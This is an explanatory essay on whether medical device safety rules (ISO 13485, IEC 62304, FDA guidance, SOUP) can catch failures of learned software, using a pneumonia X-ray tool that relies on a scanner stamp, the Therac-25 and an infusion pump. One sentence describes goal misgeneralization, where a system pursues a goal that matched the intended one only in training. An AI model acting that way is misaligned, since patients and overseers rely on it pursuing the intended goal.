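# Can inherited safety management systems catch the failures of learned AI? Evidence from medical device software

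## How medical device safety is managed and what learned software changes

Medical devices range from surgical gloves to programs that analyse X-rays, and regulators control how manufacturers work as well as what they sell. The United States issued its first manufacturing rules for devices in 1978. Regulators have since extended the same system to design and software, and are now extending it to learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Learned systems can fail in distinctive ways. For example, a program may learn to recognise a disease by a mark that happens to accompany it at one hospital, do well in testing there, and then miss patients elsewhere. The question is whether the inherited system can catch such failures or is structured in a way that misses them.

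### The inherited system

Medical device safety management centres on the quality management system, the documented procedures by which a firm designs, checks, changes and corrects its products. The device industry's international standard for these systems is ISO 13485. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, wrote the standard's 2016 edition into federal law, effective 2 February 2026, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*. This changed the wording of the US requirements more than their substance. In *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), FDA judged ISO 13485 "substantially similar" to the 1996 requirements it replaced. Later editions of the standard will not become US law until FDA amends the regulation again.

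The *Quality Management System Regulation* (eCFR, 2024) requires makers of finished devices to document a quality management system that complies with ISO 13485. The standard's design rules apply to makers of moderate-risk (class II) and high-risk (class III) devices, and to makers of any low-risk device that runs on software. A breach makes the device legally "adulterated" even if it has harmed nobody. Firms that make only components are exempt, and the definition of a component includes software.

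This approach builds in quality before the product is finished because, as FDA put it, quality "cannot be inspected or tested into products or services". Congress had already given the agency authority over design in 1990, because faulty design caused a significant proportion of recalls. The approach still reflects its origins in manufacturing. FDA's example of when a firm must investigate is a moulding process whose reject rate rises from its normal 5% to 10%. Moulded parts vary from one to the next, so a rising reject rate can reveal a problem. Copies of a program do not vary in this way, so they all share any fault and there is no reject rate to monitor.

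Risk management is the other half of the system and has its own standard, ISO 14971. Under this standard, a manufacturer lists a device's hazards (potential sources of harm), judges the risk from each and reduces it. FDA incorporated ISO 13485 but not ISO 14971. However, it reads ISO 13485 as requiring a complete risk management system. Under that reading, the firm must identify, analyse, evaluate, control and monitor risk throughout the product's life, and update its risk file when it learns of an unforeseen risk. The rules therefore allow for unforeseen risks, but how the firm learns of them is a separate question.

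A third standard, IEC 62304, governs the development and maintenance of device software. A firm bound by the design rules of ISO 13485 must both verify and validate its design. Verification means showing with objective evidence "that specified requirements have been fulfilled", according to Electropedia's *verification* (2024), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary. Validation, under Electropedia's *validation* (2024), requires the same kind of evidence that the requirements for a specific intended use have been met. Intended use means the purpose, users and patients for which the manufacturer offers the device. A thermometer that is as accurate as its specification demands passes verification, but fails validation if the night nurses it is meant for cannot read its display.

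Most medical image software reaches the US market by 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already sold. *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (Institute of Medicine, 2010) explains that the new device must have the same intended use as the older one. If the technology is also the same, the device qualifies as substantially equivalent. If the technology differs, the maker must show that the device is at least as safe and effective, with information that raises no new questions of safety and effectiveness. In *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, FDA contrasts this comparison with premarket approval, the route for high-risk devices, where the maker must demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently. FDA also cites as reassurance that fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices undergo a serious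 or moderately serious recall in a year, but the figure is reassuring only to the extent that faults are discovered.

A recall is a firm's removal or correction of a marketed product that breaks the law FDA enforces. New labels or changed settings can count as a recall, even if the device is never returned, according to FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?*. Firms nearly always start recalls themselves, and FDA then grades them from class I, where there is a reasonable chance of serious health problems or death, to class III, where harm is unlikely.

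An adverse event report is a report to the regulator of a death, an injury or a malfunction that could cause either. FDA receives more than two million a year, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. Manufacturers must report all three. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries (the injuries normally to the manufacturer) but need not report malfunctions. FDA cautions that these reports alone cannot show how often an event occurs or what caused it. Many events go unreported, and the reports don't record how often people use the device.

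### What changes when software learns

A fever alarm written by a programmer may contain a line of code that sounds a buzzer when the temperature exceeds 38 degrees. A reviewer can read that line, compare it with the specification, and test the alarm just below and just above 38.

Developers of a learned system start by collecting examples, such as chest X-rays that doctors have labelled as pneumonia or not. They then run a training procedure that adjusts the system's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers largely match the labels. Whatever rule the system follows is spread across those numbers, so nobody can inspect it line by line as they could a rule written by a programmer. The developers also have no full specification to test against, because nobody can define pneumonia in terms of pixels. If anyone could, a programmer could have written the rule directly. The firm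 therefore uses a statistical requirement, such as finding 90% of the cases in a test set.

The inherited system has never relied heavily on testing alone. FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) concerns the software firms use to run their factories and quality systems, but it repeats a principle from the agency's general guidance on software validation: testing alone is often not enough to establish that software is fit for its intended use, and firms should concentrate on preventing defects during development. With written code, a firm can do much of this by reviewing the design and the code. But a learned system can pick up a defect from its data, where code review will not find it. Firms can also control the data, by choosing which hospitals supply it and checking the labels, but they need some idea of what to look for. Without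 one, they depend on the final test far more than the inherited approach intended.

The defect is often a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but does not reliably predict it elsewhere. Ordinary training favours any feature that predicts the label, whether or not it is medically relevant. A shortcut may do no visible harm until there is a distribution shift, meaning that the data a system receives in use differs from its training data. A related failure is goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

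### An X-ray tool that passes its test

Suppose a firm trains a tool to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. At the home hospital, many of the sickest patients are X-rayed on the ward by a scanner that prints a stamp on the image, and the tool has learned to treat the stamp as a sign of pneumonia. The firm requires the tool to find at least 90% of pneumonia cases and tests it on 100 such cases.

| Pneumonia images in the home hospital's test | Number | Found by the tool | Share found |
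|---|---|---|---|
| With the ward scanner's stamp | 80 | 80 | 100% |
| Without the stamp | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| All | 100 | 92 | 92% |

The tool passes, but at a second hospital, whose scanners print no stamp, it finds only 60% of cases. The tool has not changed, and it had the same weakness on the 20 unstamped images in the first test. It passed because enough of the pneumonia images in that test had a stamp. If *s* is the share of pneumonia images with a stamp, the tool finds 0.60 + 0.40*s* of the cases, so it passes whenever *s* is at least 0.75. With 70 stamped images instead of 80, the same tool would have found 88% and failed.

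The tool formally passed verification, since 92 exceeds 90. Whether it passed validation depends on the intended use. It arguably did if the firm offers it only to the home hospital, but if the firm offers it to hospitals in general, the test did not represent that use.

Splitting the test by stamp would have shown the fault. All eight misses lie among the 20 unstamped images, and if misses fell at random that would happen less than once in a million tests. The firm needed no new data for this, only someone who thought of the stamp. (A count of false alarms might also have raised suspicion, provided that the test included enough ward patients with healthy lungs.)

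Existing rules help somewhat. FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) moved several kinds of image software, including software that looks for lung nodules on X-rays, from class III to class II and attached special conditions. The resulting regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Medical image analyzer*, requires the labelling to summarise test results split by relevant confounders, such as disease stage and imaging equipment. A firm that split the pneumonia test results by scanner would probably find the stamp, because the stamp is specific to one scanner, but it would miss a feature that cuts across the categories on its list.

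*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports a very similar problem in real data. It tested how well a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays detected pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat the condition with a chest drain, which shows on the image, and 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed one. The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The patients without drains are the untreated ones, whose lives may be at risk. A radiologist spotted the pattern while looking through the model's mistakes.

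The exact figures deserve some caution. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that the disease labels in that collection came from written radiology reports, not from a check of each image. That later study still found a similar problem in current systems that take both images and text, some of them adapted for medicine. Their average accuracy was good, but it hid a collapse in accuracy on particular findings. The study repeated its main result on a collection in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax.

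Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried several methods for finding such subsets systematically. An expert can list and label the subsets in advance, but may not think of them all. An auditor can look for patterns among the errors, but may overlook a rare one. An algorithm can group images by the model's internal features. This worked rather well on the chest X-rays, giving one group with many errors in which 17% of the images showed drains and another with few errors in which 84% did. On a set of limb X-rays, it did not usefully separate the subsets where the model performed poorly. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a reason to doubt grouping methods in general. Training tends to make a network less sensitive to incidental variation in its images, so its internal features may no longer clearly show the differences that a grouping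 method needs.

### Five steps of capture

There is no single answer to whether the safety management system works for a tool like this one. A firm may fail to anticipate a fault but still find it in testing, or miss it in testing and hear about it from a hospital six months later. It therefore helps to define capture as handling a failure at one or more of five steps.

| Step | Main provision in the inherited system | What it would take for the X-ray tool |
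|---|---|---|
| Foresee the failure | Risk analysis | Someone lists reliance on the stamp as a possible failure |
| Prevent it | Design rules and risk controls | The firm removes the stamp from the training images |
| Find it before release | Verification, validation, premarket review | The firm splits the test by stamp, or tests at a second hospital |
| Notice it in use | Complaints and adverse event reports | The second hospital realises how many cases the tool misses |
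| Trace and correct its cause | Corrective action, with a recall where necessary | The firm connects the misses with the stamp and retrains the tool |

A failure mode is a particular way in which a component or system fails to do what is needed, and it can be much harder to foresee than the hazard it leads to. Any competent risk file for the tool would list a missed pneumonia, but few would list reliance on a stamp as a cause. A firm that doesn't foresee a failure mode can still prevent it or detect its effects at a later step. Training on images from 20 hospitals might prevent the shortcut even if nobody had thought of it, and a trial at the second hospital would show the drop from 92% to 60% without anyone knowing the cause.

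Users may not notice the failure. At the second hospital, a radiologist who reads every film may catch most of the pneumonias the tool misses, and each miss will look like an ordinary error by a tool known to be imperfect. Staff cannot tell 40 misses in 100 from eight unless someone keeps count. Even then, the hospital is not required to report a malfunction, and the manufacturer may not hear about the problem.

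The division also matters for reading the evidence. A study of recalls can count only the faults that somebody noticed. A laboratory experiment can show that a fault exists without showing whether a firm working under ISO 13485 would have caught it. A system "misses by design" when a failure gets past all five steps even though the firm has done everything the rules require. If a fault gets through because the firm skipped its tests, the firm is to blame.

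FDA distinguishes a correction, which removes a fault, from a corrective action, which removes the cause so that the fault does not recur. If engineers adjusted the tool at the second hospital to flag images more readily, until it found 90% of the cases there too, that would be a correction. The tool would meet its requirement but still rely on the stamp. A corrective action requires knowing that the stamp is the cause. No line of code will show this, so engineers have to guess at a cause and test the guess. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) tested whether chest drains helped explain an earlier finding that pneumothorax models performed differently for men and women. Its models were consistently more confident on images with drains. When the researchers balanced the data so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference in performance was no longer statistically significant. A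 firm that responded to the difference only by collecting more images of the sex for which the models performed worse could have left much of the cause in place.

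## What the software standard IEC 62304 requires and how it came about

Regulators and engineers worked out the rules for device software over about thirty years. Their documents set out what a firm must do at each of the five steps of capture, so they are good evidence of what their writers assumed about how software goes wrong. They are not evidence of whether firms follow the rules, or of how much safer software becomes when they do. Even Kaestner, who helped write the latest version of the standard, calls it uncertain in *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304* whether IEC 62304 would have prevented all the problems of the Therac-25, the radiation machine behind the field's best-known accidents.

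### From the Therac-25 to a software standard

Between June 1985 and January 1987 the Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive radiation overdoses, and some of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). The machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a much stronger beam at a metal target. If an operator edited the treatment details quickly, one part of the program could miss the edit, and the machine could fire the strong beam with no target in place. This is a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of events. Leveson and Turner also described a second fault, in which a counter stored in a single byte returned to zero on every 256th step, and the program skipped a safety check when the counter was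 zero.

They were at least as critical of how AECL had handled software in general. An earlier model had hardware interlocks that could stop the beam independently of the software, but the Therac-25 relied on software for much of this protection. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It also put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. *Trustworthy Medical Device Software* (Fu, 2011) quotes an FDA memo on the company's repair plan, in which the agency complained of an apparent lack of both software specifications and a test plan.

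The US quality regulation that took effect on 1 June 1997 included design controls, which required firms to plan the work, document requirements, verify and validate the software, and hold reviews. These controls covered any device software developed after that date, whatever the device's risk class. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) explained how to apply them to software. It stated that "a developer cannot test forever" and described validation largely as building enough confidence in the product before shipping it.

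The guidance also explained why software needs different treatment from hardware. Nearly all software faults come from design and development, since copies of a program are identical. Software does not wear out, and it fails without warning. Because a program executes different commands for different inputs, a fault can stay hidden until long after release. A small change can cause serious problems elsewhere in the program, and FDA had traced most software recalls of the 1990s to changes made after the first release. FDA concluded that software engineering needs even closer managerial control than hardware engineering.

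Fu adds that small errors have small effects in most physical products, but a tiny error in software can have a huge effect. A one-inch nail that is a ten-thousandth of an inch too long still works. The difference matters for testing because good software results at two settings do not guarantee a good result between them. A radiation machine that delivers doses of 20 and 40 units correctly may still get 32 wrong.

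In 2001 the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body, published a standard for the software life cycle. IEC built on it for the first edition of IEC 62304 in 2006, adding a system of safety classes, according to AAMI's *Medical device software* (2016). A 2015 amendment revised the classes and gave firms a way to bring older products into compliance. Jama Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* reports that the amended text is still current and that a second edition is in preparation. The standard is not legally binding, but Kaestner notes that nearly all regulators expect firms to follow it.

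### The processes in order

IEC's *Medical device software* (2015) requires a firm to start with a plan that names the processes and documents the project will use and shows how the firm will trace each requirement to its tests and to any risk controls. For software that could cause unacceptable harm, the amendment added a procedure for identifying the kinds of defect that the chosen programming technology tends to introduce.

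Next, the firm writes requirements for matters such as inputs and outputs (with their ranges and limits), alarms, security and the user interface. It should word each requirement so that somebody can check objectively whether the software meets it. The firm then creates an architecture that divides the software into items and describes how they interact. Items that it does not divide further are called units. At the strictest level, the firm also writes a detailed design for every unit. IEC says this design should leave the programmer no ad hoc design decisions.

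Programmers write the units, and the firm verifies them by code review, automated analysis, tests or a combination of these. Integration testing checks that units pass data and control to each other correctly. Where applicable, it includes inputs at the edges of the permitted range and inputs that should never occur. System testing then covers every software requirement, and each test has an expected result and a pass/fail criterion.

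Before release, the firm must complete its verification, record the version and document any remaining known anomalies. An anomaly is a departure from what specifications, standards or experience lead one to expect. The firm may release software with such anomalies after evaluating them, and Kaestner gives typing errors and misaligned graphics as examples of acceptable ones. The standard does not cover validation of the finished device, even if the device consists entirely of software. A firm can therefore satisfy IEC 62304 even if a requirement was wrong from the start, and must rely on validation required elsewhere in the system to find the error.

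Maintenance begins at release. The firm collects feedback, analyses problems and puts modifications through much the same process as the original software. AAMI explains that the standard treats maintenance as being as important as development because many incidents result from servicing, including inappropriate updates.

Three further processes run throughout. In risk management, the firm works out how each item could contribute to a hazardous situation, adds controls and checks that they work. In configuration management, it records which versions make up each release and prevents unapproved changes. In problem resolution, it investigates each reported fault, notifies those affected, corrects the fault and checks that the correction worked. The firm must also look for trends across its problem reports.

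### Three safety classes

How much of this a firm must do depends on the software safety class, a grade based on the harm the software could cause. Under the amended standard, the firm assigns the class after taking into account risk controls outside the software.

| Class | Harm that could follow despite outside controls | Main work required |
|---|---|---|
| A | None, or none that poses an unacceptable risk | Planning, requirements, system testing, release records, maintenance, configuration management and problem resolution |
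| B | Unacceptable risk of a non-serious injury | All of the above, plus architecture, verification of units, integration testing and analysis of how the software could contribute to harm |
| C | Unacceptable risk of death or serious injury | All of the above, plus detailed design of units and interfaces, any separation of items needed to control risk, and stricter criteria for accepting units |

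The 2006 edition instead set the class by the severity of the possible injury, and only a hardware control could lower it. In Jama Software's recap of a talk, Kaestner says the change was meant to help firms that kept ending up in class C, and that its success is debatable. The amendment did tighten the rules for class A, which had been exempt from system testing.

The amended text counts hardware, independent software and health care procedures as outside controls. This could lower the safety class of a device like the pneumonia tool described earlier, which relied on a stamp printed by one hospital's ward scanner. A missed pneumonia can kill, so the 2006 rules would have put the tool in class C. Under the current rules, the firm could argue that a radiologist reads every film and the remaining risk is acceptable, which would put the tool in class A. That argument depends on the radiologist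 catching what the tool misses.

FDA's *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Software* (2005) took a stricter line on a related question. It told firms to grade software by the worst reasonably foreseeable outcome, as if no safeguards were in place. The grade determined how much documentation FDA wanted to see. FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) replaced that guidance.

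### Why firms must assume that software will fail

When a firm assigns a safety class, it must assume that the software will fail. The main text of the 2006 edition put the probability of failure at "100 percent". The amendment deleted that sentence but kept the rule in the flowchart for assigning classes. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, quotes the flowchart's wording as "Probability of a software failure shall be assumed to be 1".

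The reason IEC gives in an annex is that engineers have no agreed method for estimating how likely software is to fail. With hardware, a firm can run a thousand motors until some burn out and calculate a failure rate. A written program normally does the same thing every time it receives the same input in the same state. A fault therefore appears whenever its triggering conditions occur, and only then, so its frequency depends on how often users create those conditions. According to RegDesk, a regulatory information firm, FDA had similarly advised manufacturers to assume failure because software faults are systematic and ordinary probability methods do not suit them.

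The probability of harm is *P*₁ × *P*₂, where *P*₁ is the probability that a hazardous situation arises and *P*₂ is the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose that a software failure becomes hazardous only if a separate alarm also fails, which happens one time in ten, and that one hazardous situation in five injures somebody. With the software's failure probability set to 1, as the rule requires, the probability of harm is 1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. If the firm could claim that its software fails only once in 10,000 uses, the result would fall to two in a million, and that low estimate would depend mostly on the claim. The rule prevents firms from using figures like AECL's 1 in 100 billion.

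Sources disagree on whether firms should also assume a software failure probability of 1 outside classification. The Johner Institute argues that firms may use realistic probabilities in the rest of their risk analysis, and suggests at most 1 in 100 per use for new software that has been properly developed and almost completely tested. This is hard to reconcile with the amended annex, under which a firm should also set the probability to 1 when estimating risk. However, the annex is guidance and adds no requirements, and it exempts older software with enough field data to support an estimate. Engineers in other industries also disagree about estimating the probability of software failure. Daniels and Tudor report in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 accepts statistical prediction of software failures, while the aviation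 standard DO-178C rejects it.

The rule suits learned systems fairly well. A firm can conclude that its pneumonia tool might miss a case, and that a miss might be fatal, without thinking of the stamp or any other cause. The original reason for the rule seems weaker here, because the firm can measure how often the tool misses pneumonia. But the tool missed 8% of cases at the home hospital and 40% at the second, so the caution is still justified.

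Kaestner explains that the class determines how rigorous the process must be, on the assumption that closer examination of development work improves safety. The weakness is that much of the extra work in class C concerns detailed design and code structure, where the stamp would not show up.

### A boundary fault in an infusion pump

The processes work best on faults like this one in an imaginary infusion pump. The pump accepts whole-number rates from 1 to 999 millilitres an hour. It uses a small gear for rates below 100 and a large gear for rates of 100 or more. The large gear delivers ten times as much per turn. One software unit selects the gear and another sets the motor speed. The programmer of the speed unit writes "more than 100" where the design specifies "100 or more". The pump works correctly at 99 and 101, but at 100 it engages the large gear and runs the motor at the speed meant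 for the small one, so it delivers 1,000 millilitres an hour.

Real pumps have had comparable faults. Fu describes a pump whose software failed to filter out key bounce, which makes one press register as several, so it read 20 millilitres as 200. The fault contributed to injuries and deaths.

The firm has several chances to find the imaginary fault before release. Under its requirements, the delivered rate must be within 5% of the set rate across the whole range. An overdose could kill, so the software is in class C and the firm must write a detailed design for both units. A reviewer who compares the speed unit with its design may spot the wrong comparison. The class C criteria for accepting a unit include boundary conditions, where appropriate, which should lead someone to test 99, 100 and 101. An integration test of the two units at 100 would also reveal the fault. Random testing is less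 dependable, because a thousand rates picked at random would have a 37% chance of missing 100.

Suppose the firm tests only at 50 and 500, and releases the pump. A nurse sets 100, and a one-litre bag that should last ten hours is empty after one. The hospital complains, and the firm opens a problem report. Its engineers set a pump to 100 and see the fault every time. They trace the requirement for accurate delivery to the speed unit and find the faulty comparison there. After approving a change request, they correct the line, add a test at 100, rerun the other tests and search for the same mistake elsewhere. The configuration records show which pumps contain the faulty version, so the firm knows which ones to recall. Anyone can confirm by reading the line that the correction changes what the pump does only at 100.

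### Four premises, tested on a trained network

The repair went smoothly because the firm could specify the pump's behaviour, trace code to that specification, locate the fault in one place and make a change with limited effects. Many of the tasks in IEC 62304 would achieve little without these conditions, although the standard does not list them as premises. The conditions hold less well for the pneumonia tool, assuming it is a neural network, a learned system that passes an image through many layers of simple calculations.

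The firm's 90% requirement specifies the tool's behaviour only across the test set as a whole, and leaves open what the tool should do with any particular image. The pump broke its requirement the first time it ran at 100, but the pneumonia tool can miss one patient or even eight without breaking its own, so the firm may see no problem to investigate.

Specifications for written software are often poor too. Fu argues that software safety failures tend to start with poor specifications, and points out that IEC 62304 governs how firms develop software but doesn't set the requirements themselves. If a requirement is vague, a programmer has to decide what the code should do, and a reviewer can see that decision in the code and question it. In a learned system, by contrast, training determines what the software does in such cases, based on whatever predicts the labels.

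The firm can trace the requirement to the network as a whole, and from there to the test, but not to particular numbers inside the network. This matters because tracing also exposes code that serves no requirement. If a programmer had written a routine to look for a scanner's stamp, a reviewer would have asked what it was for. The network contains the equivalent of that routine, but nobody can tell which numbers carry it out.

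Testing has the same problem. IEC 62304 distinguishes black-box tests, which compare software with its specification, from white-box tests, which use knowledge of how the software works inside to find faults in what the programmers built. Its annex suggests that a firm might need both kinds to test a product fully. With a trained network, the firm has to rely mainly on black-box tests, which are limited by the specification.

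The fault also has no single location in the network, and changing any one internal number would probably make little difference. The standard formally allows for this, because the firm decides how finely to divide its software and can declare the whole network a single unit. The firm must then document a design detailed enough for somebody to implement that unit correctly. A description of the training data and procedure might qualify, but a second training run from a different random starting point would produce different numbers and perhaps a different shortcut.

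Engineers who suspect the stamp can still confirm that it is the cause by covering the stamps and checking whether the tool's answers change. They can then find its source in the training images. Training data is often the most useful place to look for the cause of a learned system's failure, so a firm needs to keep careful records of it.

The effect of a change is the hardest to bound. Suppose the firm removes the stamps from its training images and retrains the tool, which now finds 94 of the 100 test cases instead of 92. Retraining can alter every internal number, so the tool might find seven cases it used to miss and miss five it used to find. The firm could not tell from the changed numbers which patients' cases the tool now misses.

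Written software does not inherently have this property. FDA warned in 2002 that small changes can cause serious problems elsewhere in the software. Firms achieve the property by separating software items, defining the connections between them and retesting. A network has little that can be separated, but it is easy to retest. The firm can run thousands of stored images through the new version and compare each answer with the old version's. This would reveal the five new misses and is a stronger check than many makers of physical devices can manage, but it covers only the kinds of patient in the stored images.

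### Does an open standard answer the objection?

Defenders of the standard can reply, with support from its text, that it governs process and leaves the method to the firm. It prescribes no particular life cycle, allows approaches in which developers do not know all the requirements at the start, and lets firms choose how to verify units. Its definition of a software item includes "control data", which can reasonably cover a neural network's weights. For software in safety classes B and C, firms must also control the development tools and settings that could affect the software, so a careful firm would include its training settings and data.

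Nothing in IEC 62304 prevents a firm from handling learned systems well. The 2015 rule on categories of defect is probably the best support for this view. Under that rule, a firm that trains a network can treat training as its programming technology, list shortcuts among the expected defects, and produce evidence that they do not create an unacceptable risk.

The same openness lets another firm do much less. It could list ordinary coding errors as its defect categories, test the network against the 90% requirement and keep immaculate records. An auditor who knew little about machine learning might find nothing wrong. Whether that firm had complied depends on how one reads the duty, described in IEC's annex, to consider all "reasonably foreseeable" risks. More risks become foreseeable as researchers publish. Since Oakden-Rayner and colleagues published their findings on chest drains, a firm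 building a tool for collapsed lungs could hardly call that failure unforeseeable, though it could still say that of a shortcut nobody has described yet.

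## Software of unknown provenance and pretrained models

Infusion pump makers buy or download an operating system rather than write one from scratch. They do the same for the libraries that draw the screen or read files, and they often cannot see the code of these components, let alone review all of it. IEC 62304 has had rules for such components since its first edition. These rules are how the inherited safety system handles parts that a firm cannot fully inspect, so they are the obvious ones to apply to a neural network that someone else has trained.

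### What counts as SOUP

The standard calls these components software of unknown provenance, or SOUP. IEC's definition covers off-the-shelf software, such as an operating system, that is generally available and was not developed for the medical device. It also covers previously developed software that lacks adequate records of its development, such as a dose calculator that the firm's own engineers wrote ten years ago for another product and never documented.

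The 2015 amendment added a note that a device's entire software system cannot be SOUP. A manufacturer cannot, for example, download a complete diagnostic program and treat all of it as SOUP. The Johner Institute suspects that manufacturers had been making dubious arguments to auditors.

*Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (Stirbu, Granlund et al., 2021) notes that few of the standard's clauses concern SOUP, but they can require considerable work. The table applies the main duties to a library that opens X-ray files for the pneumonia tool.

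| Duty | Clause | Example: a library that opens X-ray files |
|---|---|---|
| State what the component must do | 5.3.3 | Return every pixel value exactly as the file stores it |
| State what hardware and software it needs | 5.3.4 | Processor, memory and operating system |
| Plan how to integrate and test it | 5.1.5 | Open files from each supported scanner and compare the pixels |
| Plan how to manage the risks it brings | 5.1.7 | Treat a corrupted image as a possible cause of a missed pneumonia |
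| Review the anomalies its supplier publishes | 7.1.3 | Learn that it misreads one compressed format, and block that format |
| Record exactly which component the device contains | 8.1.2 | Name, supplier and version |
| Assess the effect of changes, including new versions | 7.4.1, 7.4.2 | Read the release notes and retest the functions that changed |

The firm does not have to specify everything the component can do. The Johner Institute explains that, for an operating system, the firm specifies and tests only what the device uses, such as disk access. IEC 62304 also does not require the firm to audit the supplier. The duties to state requirements and test integration apply only in safety classes B and C, so a firm that had successfully argued that its pneumonia tool belonged in class A would have neither duty.

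### FDA's off-the-shelf software

FDA's counterpart is off-the-shelf software, a generally available component over which the manufacturer "cannot claim complete software life cycle control". FDA's *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023), which updates guidance from 1999, states that the manufacturer generally gives up this control but remains responsible for the safety and effectiveness of the device.

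Much of the paperwork FDA recommends matches the SOUP duties: a description with version and patch numbers, a risk assessment, test results and a current list of known defects. FDA also asks the firm to describe the component's expected design limitations and to validate the device with every allowed version of the component. Ideally, the device checks at startup that it has the right version and, if it does not, warns the operator and shuts down to a safe state.

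The guidance is stricter than IEC 62304 for devices whose software could probably kill or seriously injure someone if it failed. The firm should also assure FDA that the component's developer used suitable methods, for example by reviewing the developer's design and test records. It should show how it will keep supporting the device if the developer changes or abandons the component. If the firm cannot assure FDA about the developer's methods, and the remaining risk is unacceptable, the component may be unsuitable for the device. A supplier that does not want to show customers its records can file them confidentially with FDA.

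FDA assesses severity before counting any risk controls, so the pneumonia tool would need this extra evidence even if a radiologist read every film. The Johner Institute expects many off-the-shelf components to be unable to meet the requirement. It also notes that FDA does not let firms treat proprietary software without adequate records as off-the-shelf. The undocumented dose calculator is therefore SOUP under IEC 62304 but does not qualify as off-the-shelf software with FDA.

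The guidance contains little about learned systems. It notes that off-the-shelf software may use machine learning and refers readers to FDA's other guidance. One of its examples is a learned program that screens images for retinal disease, but the off-the-shelf parts listed for that program are cloud platforms and operating systems.

### Proposals to treat trained models as SOUP

Stirbu and colleagues propose extending the SOUP rules to third-party machine learning models. A device can use such a model as a library built into its program, as a service the program contacts, or as data the program loads when it runs. They argue that the model technically qualifies as SOUP in all three cases.

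Their main addition is documentation from the model's developer. It should cover at least the input data, the algorithm's design and the decisions based on its output, in enough detail for the manufacturer to control the risks. If the developer also supplies validation data, the manufacturer should use it in integration tests. These tests would catch an installation error, such as black and white being reversed in every image, but a correctly installed model would pass even if it relied on shortcuts.

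They also want version control to cover training data and experiments as well as code, which they say medical regulation had not yet addressed. Manufacturers should review models for security threats and may need to monitor them for bias that emerges in use. Checking that the monitoring suits the model may require access to the training data.

The proposal does not explain what a manufacturer should do if the developer cannot or will not supply the documentation, or what an anomaly list for a model would contain. Stirbu and colleagues also do not try it on an actual device. The proposal is in some tension with the category it extends, because the SOUP rules let firms use components with poor records, while the proposal works only if the records are good.

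In *Evaluating Pre-trained 3rd Party AI Models in Medical Device Software Development*, St John Lynch, McHugh and colleagues (2025) call pretrained models "a special kind of SOUP" and argue that the ordinary SOUP duties do not adequately cover the risks. Their checklist covers a model's structure, training data, original task, performance on that task and resistance to noisy images, among other things. They compared it with a 2024 Chinese standard on pretrained models in medical devices, and found no equivalent work under way at IEC or the European standards bodies. They say the manufacturer should verify and validate for the worst case if the source data is unavailable.

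They also surveyed 44 people at a medical device cybersecurity conference in October 2025. Asked what a pretrained model was, 34% chose SOUP, 43% an "AI component" and 14% an integrated software item. St John Lynch and colleagues see this as evidence of confusion, but a well-informed person could have defended more than one answer, because all SOUP is a kind of software item under IEC 62304. About four people (9%) were not sure whether pretrained models went into their products at all. If the sample were larger, this would worry me more than the split over categories, because a firm cannot carry out any of the SOUP duties for a component it does not know it has.

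### The X-ray tool on a downloaded network

Suppose the firm making the pneumonia tool has too few labelled X-rays to train a large network from scratch. It downloads ResNet-50, a network trained to sort ordinary photographs into categories. St John Lynch and colleagues report that radiology devices typically start from models of this kind, which have already learned to pick out edges, shapes and objects. ResNet-50 reduces each image to 2,048 numbers, and its last layer converts those into a category such as "dog" or "taxi". The firm replaces the last layer with one it trains to convert the 2,048 numbers into a pneumonia score, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

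The firm can easily record the network's version and state the hardware and supporting software. The network is a file of about 25 million numbers, and a checksum (a short code computed from the whole file) will confirm that every device holds the copy the firm tested. If a researcher later reports a problem with that version, the firm will know which of its products contain it.

Stating what the component must do is harder. The firm can specify that the network takes in an image and returns 2,048 numbers, but it cannot say what those numbers should be for any particular X-ray. It could require them to be good enough for the last layer to find 90% of pneumonias, but that only repeats the requirement for the whole tool. A tester can reject a file library for returning one wrong pixel, but has no correct values to check the network's numbers against.

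The Johner Institute describes a similar difficulty with software inside purchased hardware, such as a modem chip. The manufacturer cannot tell which of the chip's functions the software performs, so it cannot write requirements for that software. The institute advises against calling such software SOUP and recommends managing the risk at the level of the whole component or the system. If the manufacturer applied this advice to the network, it would rely mostly on validating the finished tool, but the home hospital's test missed the stamp.

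The review of published anomalies may reveal nothing about scanner stamps. The supplier might list three anomalies: the download fails on an old operating system, the sample code swaps two colours, and the network runs slowly on certain processors. Once the firm finds that none of them could hurt a patient and files the review, it has met its obligation.

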